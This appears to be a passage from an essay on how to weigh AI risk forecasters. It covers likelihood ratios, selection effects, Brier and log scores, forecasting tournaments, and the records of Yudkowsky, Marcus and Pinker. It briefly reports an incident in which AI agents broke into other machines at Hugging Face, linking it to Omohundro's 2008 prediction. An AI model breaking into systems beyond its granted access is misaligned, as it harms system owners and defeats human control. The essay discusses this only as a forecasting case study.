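| Always warns | 100 | 100% | 100 | 57% |
| Warns at random | 800 | 2% | 16 | 9% |

One correct warning raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 10% to 34%, but it raises the chance that the forecaster is one who warns every year from 10% to 57%.

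In this example, a second correct warning in another disaster year lowers the chance that a forecaster is skilled to 26%. On average, 36 of the 60 skilled forecasters would give one, along with all 100 who always warn and almost none of the others, so most of those who give two correct warnings always warn.

Now suppose the institution learns that the forecaster was silent in ten earlier years, all of them quiet. A skilled forecaster stays silent in 97% of quiet years and a random one in 98%, so:

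skilled: 60 × 0.97¹⁰ = 44.2

always warns: 100 × 0 = 0

random: 16 × 0.98¹⁰ = 13.1

44.2 ÷ (44.2 + 13.1) = 77%

Ten years in which the forecaster gave no warning more than double the chance that the forecaster has skill, and they raise the chance that the next warning is right by even more. If disasters happen in one year in 20, the next warning from someone known only for one success has about a 7% chance of being right, barely above the 5% base rate. If that person also has a record of ten years without a warning, the chance is 47%.

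In this example, a single year without a warning would have been enough to rule out a forecaster who always warns. Real alarmists are occasionally quiet for a year, so a longer record is safer. A forecaster can also be useful despite a few false alarms. In 1966, according to Scientific American, Paul Samuelson joked that Wall Street indexes had predicted nine of the last five recessions. He meant it as an insult, but a warning that is right five times out of nine about something as uncommon as a recession could be quite useful, depending on how much harm the false alarms do.

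AI warnings rarely come once a year, and many cover a decade or more, so it is harder to count the times a dissenter did not warn. An institution can look for occasions when the dissenter studied something that alarmed other people and was not alarmed. Silence from someone who wasn't paying attention adds no reason for trust. A correct warning about one new model also adds little if the dissenter treated every new model as a sign of imminent catastrophe.

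The same calculation applies to people who reassure. A skilled forecaster gives no warning in 97% of quiet years, and someone who never warns gives none in 100% of them. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so an uneventful 2025 was almost no evidence about the judgment of those who had expected one. A disaster provides more evidence, because the skilled forecaster misses it 40% of the time and someone who never warns always misses it. Missing one therefore cuts the odds that a forecaster is skilled by 60%.

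A success can be stronger evidence of ability when it follows a dismissal. Denrell, Liu and Maslach describe a model with equal numbers of able and less able people, who succeed 60% and 40% of the time on a first attempt. Those who fail have less money and fewer contacts afterwards, which reduces their chances on the second attempt to 50% and 20%. Of those who fail and then succeed, 62.5% are able, compared with about 53% of those who succeed and then fail, even though everyone in both groups has one success. The researchers also found that Canadian ice hockey players who reached the top professional league without having been picked for the junior league scored more points there than those who had been picked.

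Accounting for access to information could raise trust in a dismissed dissenter who forecast an incident from public documents when experts with internal data missed it. It could also count against the same person later, because fame brings private briefings that would help anyone forecast better. But the argument depends on lack of access reducing poor forecasters' chances of being right by a larger proportion than good forecasters' chances. Lack of access makes no difference if a forecast requires only a strong opinion and a place to publish it.

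### When many people dissent

Suppose 200 people each warn at random in 2% of years and none has any skill. When a disaster comes, the chance that at least one of them had warned of it is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

Suppose 200 people each warn of a disaster by guessing, with an independent 2% chance of being right each time. On average, four of them will be right. Journalists will find them and ask how they knew, and they will have an answer. A correct warning is therefore almost worthless as evidence that anyone could have foreseen the disaster. With 10,000 people guessing this way, four on average would correctly warn of two disasters in a row.

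The size of the crowd does not change the 34% in the earlier example, because that figure already includes the people who warn at random. But an official who hears only from the person who was right may forget them, compare skill with a 2% chance of a lucky guess, and conclude that skill is 30 times more likely to explain the success. The official would then be ignoring that random forecasters were eight times as common as skilled ones, and would be leaving out the people who always warn.

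McKenzie and Amin asked students at the University of California, San Diego, to judge strangers who claimed to predict the future, and concluded that ordinary people take account of how unusual a predicted event is. This instinct is sound when one stranger makes one prediction, but it misleads when hundreds of people have made predictions and the listener hears about only one of them.

Omohundro's 2008 paper looks remarkable after the Hugging Face incident, partly because readers now know which old papers to open. To judge how remarkable it is, an institution could collect other predictions about advanced AI from around 2008, ideally by a rule that doesn't mention break-ins, and count how many were as specific but wrong. Choosing a panel in advance avoids this hindsight problem. If the institution names three people before the event and one of them is right, it knows how many people had a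 chance to be right by luck.

Fame adds to this selection effect. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, from Fang's own business school, NYU Stern, reports her worry that forecaster-of-the-year prizes could go to "a procession of cranks". According to Big Think, a different economist tops the Wall Street Journal's ranking almost every year, as one would expect if the results were mostly luck.

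Forecasting skill exists and lasts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that in a large tournament Tetlock helped run, about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. They earned it by answering many questions, so luck is much less likely to explain their success than it is to explain a single famous prediction.

### Failed prophecies of doom

If one success is weak evidence about a person, the history of similar warnings may be a better guide. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) cites past predictions of catastrophe to argue that people should treat fears about AI with some skepticism. In 1963 Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, head of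 the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000.

Base rates improve ordinary forecasts. The Monkey Cage (2012) describes an experiment with 308 people who forecast figures such as the Dow Jones share index. Those who learned how often changes of various sizes had happened the year before, or how far off their own last forecasts had been, were 10 to 15% more accurate than the rest. But those people had a year of comparable changes to go by, whereas the base rate for forecasts of doom depends on which forecasts count as comparable. There are many failures if we include every religious sect that set a date for the end of the world, but very few if we include only forecasts by specialists about a technology they were building.

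Palladium describes an earlier warning that is hard to classify as right or wrong. After the First World War, writers throughout the West feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation, and some expected this to happen through the indiscriminate bombing of cities. The bombing came, but civilisation survived. The fear also helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. A prediction can turn out wrong because people heeded it, although the League and the treaty plainly did not prevent the next war.

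Defenders of AI warnings reply, more fundamentally, that nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction. On this view, the failure of past extinction forecasts has a likelihood ratio of 1, because survivors will always find that such forecasts failed, whether the forecasters were foolish or humanity was extremely lucky. In 2010 Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom coined the term *anthropic shadow* for how the need for surviving observers hides part of the record of past catastrophes.

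The reply does not apply to most of Bailey's examples. Many people would have survived Ehrlich's famine or the loss of most animal species, and they could have confirmed the forecasts. Those failed forecasts count fully against the people who made them, and to some extent against forecasters who reason the same way. The reply also fails for AI disasters that most people would survive, including one that kills a tenth of the world's population.

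Even for extinction, philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of how large the risk was. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but he would still be silly not to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the dangers were smaller than people feared.

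Humanity's survival so far isn't very strong evidence that extinction risks are low, because there have been few serious dangers to survive. Suppose there were four. If each had a 25% chance of killing everyone, humanity had a 32% chance of surviving them all. If each had a 1% chance, humanity had a 96% chance. Survival is therefore three times as likely if the risks were 1% than if they were 25%. That is a reason to lower one's estimate of such risks, but a persuasive argument about AI in particular could easily outweigh it.

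Bailey begins by saying that human beings are terrible at foresight. If he is right, forecasts that AI will be safe are no more reliable than forecasts of disaster, and an institution should be less sure of both, though Bailey does not draw this conclusion.

### Predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards

Omohundro described machines that would break into other machines 18 years before OpenAI's agents did it. Suppose another researcher, who had never thought about AI, read about Hugging Face in August 2026 and wrote down the same theory. The theory and the evidence are identical, so it seems odd that Omohundro's version should deserve more belief. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought successful prediction gave a theory special support, whereas John Stuart Mill thought it mainly impressed the uninformed. Philosophers now call the second researcher's method *accommodation*,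 which means building a theory to fit known facts.

Patrick Maher argued for the value of prediction in 1988 with an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another correctly announces all 99 results before they happen and then predicts the hundredth. Their lists are identical, but any sensible person would bet with the second, who must have some method that works. The first person's guess is no better than anyone's. The correct advance predictions are evidence that the method is reliable, and so a reason to trust its next prediction.

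A single correct warning is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Half of all guessers call one coin toss correctly, whereas calling 99 in a row by luck is practically impossible. A correct warning about an unlikely disaster is stronger evidence than one correct toss, but still far weaker than 99.

Roger White made a related argument in 2003. When someone builds a theory to fit the facts, that aim already explains why it fits. When the theory came first, a good explanation of the fit is that the theorist had a reliable way of reaching the truth. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, more cautious, pointed out in 2004 that a theorist who knows all the data can *overfit*, adding complications to match chance patterns that will not recur. A theory that correctly predicted new data is less likely to have this fault. But if a theorist is known to have guarded against overfitting, fitting a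 theory to known data has no such disadvantage, and can even be better because it uses more data.

Eric Barnes argues in *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008) that an expert who commits to a theory before the evidence arrives probably has background knowledge that makes it plausible, and that success suggests this knowledge is sound. Outsiders who can't examine the knowledge directly can reasonably rely on that signal, but people who can examine it need the signal less. Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus would be hot, but he had published his background beliefs, and physicists could see that they were wrong.

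On all four accounts, the date of a prediction matters mainly as evidence of how someone reached it. An institution that cannot judge Omohundro's argument should give weight to its 2008 publication date. But an institution with competent specialists can ask them whether goal-seeking would lead a system to seek access, and their answer wouldn't depend on when he wrote the argument. If a dissenter's stated reasons pointed to the wrong route, the method was faulty, however early the prediction was. The researcher who wrote in August 2026 may have the better method and have started late, and can show this by forecasting the next incident.

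## Scoring the whole record of AI forecasters

One more correct forecast would improve that researcher's standing only a little. To tell a good method from luck, an institution needs a long track record and a score that accounts for how confident each forecast was.

### Two scores for one event

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* There are two common ways to measure how far off both groups were.

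The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and both groups did much worse than that on this question.

The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

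log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

Log scores are measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores 1 bit, one who gave it 25% scores 2, and each further halving adds another. The superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, score 5.44 bits, and the experts, who gave it 8.6%, score 3.54. The difference of 1.90 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 8.6 divided by 2.3, or about 3.7. Adding up differences in log scores over many independent questions is therefore equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios.

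| | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.955 | 5.44 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Domain experts | 0.835 | 3.54 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have come out only slightly ahead. Someone who gives low probabilities to everything improves their score a little at a time for years and then loses all those gains on one surprise, so a record without surprises makes them look like a better forecaster than they are.

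Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* shows that someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time can expect a Brier score of 0.16. If the same person exaggerates and says 100%, the expected score worsens to 0.20. Under the log score, a single miss at 100% brings an infinite penalty.

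The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose one adviser gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. A planner would prepare very differently for those two risks, so the log score is the better guide here. However, a single careless forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite log penalty, however good the rest of the record is, so an institution may want to report both scores.

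Neither score means much unless the forecasters answered the same questions, because someone who forecasts only near-certain events will look skilled. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) therefore defines skill as consistently strong relative performance over many questions, and notes that researchers usually adjust scores for question difficulty.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is truly better by 0.02 on the Brier score. That is a modest but useful advantage. On any single question luck matters much more, so let the difference between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The number of questions needed to tell them apart is:

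n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 21² = 441

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good forecasters. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

A short record can't reliably rank two decent forecasters. With 38 questions, the test would detect the difference only about 13% of the time, and the worse forecaster would be ahead about one time in five. With ten questions, the worse forecaster would be ahead one time in three. A short record can still identify a terrible forecaster, because large differences take far fewer questions to detect. If the true gap is 0.10, 18 questions are enough.

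The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. One unexpectedly strong model may exceed the forecasts on four tests at once. If the questions come in groups of four and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the institution needs about 1,100 questions instead of 440.

The forecasting site Metaculus ran into this problem when it compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points, a clear result. Any remaining gap is too small to detect with this number of questions,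 so the summer comparison does not prove that the bots have caught up.

Few people who forecast AI's long-run effects have answered even 38 shared questions whose answers are now known. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good forecasts and good arguments. The organizers intended the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment to bring the two groups together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports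 that their views did not converge.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and in September of that year the institute published an accuracy report. The AI outcomes surprised both groups:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
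| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures for the three tests seem to be the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on that measure, not 100%, but 9.7% is still very low.

The four outcomes are not independent, because language models' faster-than-expected improvement largely explains all four. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. If the four outcomes amount to a single surprise, the typical ratio of about 3 to 1 is closer to the truth.

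The experts' lead on AI may also reflect greater optimism about technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If specialists generally expect more from technology than generalists do, the experts were partly right about language models for a reason that had little to do with AI.

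Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. An institution should therefore compare any adviser's record with a simple extension of the trend, as well as with other advisers' records. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the extended trend.

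A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than the forecast of one person picked from the group. A dissenter therefore starts at a disadvantage and needs either unusually good reasons or a long record of being right when they depart from the median.

### What the missing correlation can show

The organisers hoped short-run accuracy would show whose long-run fears to trust. They compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero and none was significant, so the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

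In this group, at least, overall short-run accuracy doesn't favour either side's estimate, which takes away a common argument from each. Sceptics of AI risk often point out that superforecasters, with their proven accuracy, give low estimates of catastrophe. People who warn about the risk answer that the same superforecasters failed to foresee AI's progress.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-run questions despite this result. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction, even before allowing for luck in the scores. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3 in either direction. At that strength, people in the more skilled half would be in the more worried half about 60% of the time, or in the less worried half if the correlation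 were negative. An institution would want to know about a link that strong, and this tournament could easily have missed it.

The participants were also similar in skill. Most were capable forecasters, which makes the effect of skill hard to detect, just as height seems to matter little among professional basketball players. The questions also covered a mixture of topics, and someone who correctly forecast the price of hydrogen may know nothing useful about misalignment.

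Some of the long-run estimates may be far better than others despite the null result, but we cannot tell which from the first 38 answers.

A missed forecast about AI progress can be a reason to change a long-run risk estimate, whatever it implies about the forecaster's skill. When the institute asked experts in spring 2026 about the risk of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median forecast was 2% if AI progress was slow until 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. If, for simplicity, these are the only two possibilities, an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 2.8%. If a run of surprising test results raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the estimate should more than double to 6%, even if the expert's opinion of who forecasts well stays the same.

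More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, and if he doesn't, only 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour. Either result would help only slightly to settle the wider dispute over existential risk. In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried camp put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical camp put it at 0.12%.

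### The expert panel

A single tournament records what people believed in one year. To track how beliefs change, the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim of collecting forecasts that are precise enough to check.

Expert surveys show why repetition is worthwhile. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, later compared their median dates with events. The experts were too early on six milestones, too late on six, and exactly right in expecting AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different respondents. This time nine milestones arrived before the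 median date, and none arrived on time or later. Three had already been reached before the survey. The experts expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

Alexander suggests that many respondents had no worked-out view and just named a number of years that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, the typical date moved back by three years while six years passed. If he is right, the 2016 experts said "six or seven years" about the essay and would have given much the same answer in another year, so they were right because of when Grace happened to ask. An institution that hired them in 2021 because of the first survey would have mistaken lucky timing for forecasting skill.

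So far the new panel has also tended to expect too little progress. At the end of 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

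A reader pointed out below the article that this version of the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The previous leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. Five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 12% to 62%. The forecast for 2026 has failed under the institute's rules, which count the highest score, but the claim that AI reached the 2030 level four years early depends on a handful of problems. The panel's forecasts also varied widely around the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

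Mathematics may provide a clearer case. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was claiming a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If the experts spread their 60% evenly over 15 years, they gave it only a 4% chance of happening in the first year. If the solution holds up, they will have been right about the event but will have expected it far too late.

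Superforecasters predicted an earlier date for AI to beat them than other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing contest between people and machines. Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that the institute's short summary gave a misleading picture of the full report. Later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* counted 17 AI entries above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking. Parity still falls short of the win that the superforecasters predicted. The projected date of parity also depends slightly on the scoring scale. In the institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier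 to Interpret*, switching from the Brier score to a rescaled index shifted that date but did not change the order of the entries.

The panel's forecasts about harm are the most useful for judging warnings, because some of them can be checked soon. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16% to 18% by that year.

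Panellists also recorded how they thought it would happen. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next. When an event of this size comes, judges will be able to compare its cause with the reasons the panel recorded years before. Nobody could do this properly for the early warners.

The median expert in the same survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This came close to meeting the condition, but the forecast remains open because the models had already been released. Anyone who had predicted a government clampdown that month will feel entitled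 to credit, but the question was clearly limited to initial releases before the suspension happened.

Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute launched its LEAP panel, readers noticed that one question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than how likely they thought that progress was. The institute then corrected its account, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

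The panel forecasts AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In the next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year jump in life expectancy. This range makes the panel a fairer test than a list of warnings, since the results will eventually show which panellists overestimate both the benefits and the dangers.

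### Yudkowsky's record

Famous individuals have rarely submitted to this kind of test, so people argue about their records using examples. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasting record. Garfinkel was reacting partly to an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote as though humanity was almost certain to die soon. He thought many readers had accepted this because of who wrote it.

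Besides the forecast about nanotechnology, Garfinkel cited Yudkowsky's early belief that his own small team had a good chance of building AGI by about 2010. He also cited Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would advance in a sudden leap within one project, without needing much computing power. The first belief was wrong, and the second has done badly so far. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

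Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that innovators will always have mixed records, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that innovators are valuable because they show others which ideas to take seriously. Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky says 90% when he should say 45%, the difference would seldom change which research projects a funder chooses.

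That error would score very badly. Someone who says 90% about events that happen 45% of the time can expect a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Ngo is right that a person can be a bad forecaster in this sense and still be among the most useful people to read.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that decisions often do depend on the numbers. Preventing an engineered pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000 for someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, but in more than half of futures for someone who puts that risk below 50%. Two funders with those beliefs would spend their money in completely different ways. Ngo and Shah are describing different tasks, since an institution looking for neglected dangers can use Yudkowsky's ideas without his probabilities, but one dividing a budget needs probabilities and should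 get them elsewhere.

Garfinkel later wrote that he had read some old papers and mailing lists, come away with a poor impression, and used the examples that came to mind first. He had called them cherry-picked in the original, but now thought he should have explained how he chose them and defended his conclusion about deference more fully. He also said he might drop one of the more disputed examples. He did not withdraw his main charge, that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He noted that although Yudkowsky was young when he made the nanotechnology forecast, it closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI now.

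Garfinkel added that being first to take an idea seriously is some evidence of insight, but overconfidence also leads people to adopt ideas early. Someone who dismissed the idea and later changed their mind has at least shown that they can be persuaded by evidence.

The Olympiad gives Yudkowsky a success to set against these failures. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to be smoother and more predictable, compared forecasts of whether an AI would be capable of gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano settled on 8% or less. They staked credit rather than money, and Christiano wrote in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit. That is the right amount:

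likelihood ratio = 16% ÷ 8% = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit

An observer who had given Yudkowsky's view of AI progress a 10% chance of being the better guide should now give it 18%. Raising that chance from 10% to above 90% would take seven independent wins of this size. If there had been no gold, the odds on Yudkowsky's view would have fallen only slightly, to 0.91 times their earlier value (84% divided by 92%).

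Yudkowsky's forecast was also better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, by a factor of about 7. But he still thought gold was unlikely, and his Brier score of 0.71 on this question was worse than a forecast of 50% would have earned. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in the contest. The winning systems in 2025 solved the other five problems but not that one. The result supports Yudkowsky on the speed of progress in mathematics. It has little bearing on whether AI will kill anyone, because Christiano takes that danger seriously too.

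### Marcus and Pinker

The same standards apply to people who have told the public to expect less. Gary Marcus is the easier of the two best-known sceptics to score, because he publishes dated predictions:

| Marcus's claim | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, the method behind current AI, is "hitting a wall" | March 2022 | Wrong as most people read it |
| GPT-4 will still make foolish errors and invent facts, and will not be AGI | December 2022 | Right |
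| There will be no AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | Right |
| AI agents will be hyped but unreliable in 2025, except perhaps in narrow uses | January 2025 | Mostly right, with programming as a large exception |
| AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Not yet due |

Counting Marcus's correct predictions overstates his record, because his opponents also thought most of those outcomes likely. If Marcus gave AGI in 2025 a 1% chance and the average expert gave it 3%, its failure to arrive yields a likelihood ratio of 0.99 divided by 0.97, or about 1.02, in his favor. He does deserve credit relative to Elon Musk, who guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any person by around the end of 2025. Someone who warns about AI risk and wants to discount Marcus's predictions for being safe would also have to discount other people's safe warnings.

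The claim about the wall was riskier, and later results have counted against it. Systems built on deep learning won gold at the Olympiad and found unknown flaws in software. Marcus replies that he was talking about making the same networks bigger, which he said would not cure their unreliability. He also argues that the newer systems improved because their developers added tools such as code interpreters, making them the sort of hybrid he had long recommended. His reply has some merit, since the 2022 article did call for hybrids and AI models do still invent facts. But the headline gave no date or measure of success, so nobody can say what result would have counted against the narrower version of the claim. It should go on his record as a miss with his explanation beside it, the same treatment any other forecaster would get.

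The last claim in the table comes from Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the tasks, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Marcus's side of the bet is good for anyone who puts the chance of at least eight tasks below 91%. If Marcus wins, Brundage will have been badly overconfident, but Marcus will have shown only that he was right to doubt a near certainty. To learn more from the result, an institution would have to ask Marcus for his probability before the deadline.

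The psychologist Steven Pinker has made fewer checkable claims, and the best-known collection of them comes from an opponent. In an open letter, Alexander accuses Pinker of having doubted at each stage that AI would get much better. Early language models failed at simple problems such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted in 2022 that larger models would solve them, and says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum the following year, so by Alexander's account Pinker was wrong.

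In 2023 Pinker observed that AI models still could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Whether that was wrong depends on the measure. METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that Alexander himself cites, has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year. Pinker's score also depends on what probability he meant by "doubt". If judges decide that the growth was exponential, he loses 3.3 bits if he meant a 10% chance of it and 1.3 bits if he meant 40%.

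Pinker says his main contribution has been arguments about why AI may not be so dangerous. He holds that intelligence is not a single quantity, so any system will be good at some problems and bad at others, and that even a clever machine has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. These arguments don't depend on his wrong guess that GPT-4 would fail at sums, so that error is better evidence of how well he judges the pace of AI than of whether his case against catastrophe is sound. Yudkowsky's admirers likewise separate his ideas from the dates he predicted.

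Ranking these three men would be a mistake. They have not answered the same questions, and for each of them the number of publicly disputed forecasts that were risky, clearly worded and have since resolved is closer to five than to 440.

### Why hand-picked lists mislead

Garfinkel chose examples to show that Yudkowsky was unreliable, and Alexander chose some to show that Pinker was. Both lists may be accurate and still be weak evidence. Suppose two forecasters have each made 200 predictions with 90% confidence. One is well calibrated and right 90% of the time, while the other is right only 60% of the time. The first has about 20 misses and the second about 80, so a critic could list ten misses for either, and an admirer could list ten hits. Both kinds of list therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

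A random sample is far more informative. If someone picks 20 of a forecaster's predictions at random and seven are wrong, that result is more than 80 times as likely for the bad forecaster as for the good one. Those seven misses are stronger evidence than the critic's ten because the critic would have kept looking until finding ten.

Before reading anything, an institution can choose a period and a place of publication, such as everything a person posted in 2023, and then grade every claim that has a date and a checkable outcome. The AI Futures Project came close to this when it graded all its scenario's predictions for 2025 together. Claims too vague to grade should be counted separately and their number reported, because they make up almost all of some people's public records.

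Even a complete list favours cautious forecasters, as Ngo complained, because the easiest way to avoid misses is to predict what everyone already expects. The remedy is to score each claim by how much better or worse it did than the expert consensus at the time. Someone who only repeats the consensus will then score about zero, however often the consensus is right.

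## Judging the argument when the record cannot decide

An institution can score a claim against the consensus only after the claim's date has passed, and many forecasts of an AI catastrophe look decades ahead. Skill on short-range questions doesn't show which of these forecasts to trust, since in the 2022 tournament it showed no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. The institution can still ask who has been accurate about other things, or it can try to judge the argument itself.

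### Accuracy or argument

The case for relying on measured accuracy starts with the problem that officials who can't check a technical argument tend to respond to its fluency. A fluent argument is easy to produce, while good scores on several hundred questions are very hard to fake. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophical paper on whom to believe when experts disagree, calls it extremely unpromising for outsiders to assess the issue for themselves, because training gives the experts such an advantage.

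Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite position. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that readers have to evaluate the arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, but Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares see this split as a sign of an immature field. They compare the AI companies to engineers who grow larger and larger bombs without understanding them, and say that a lack of consensus in that situation is not reassuring.

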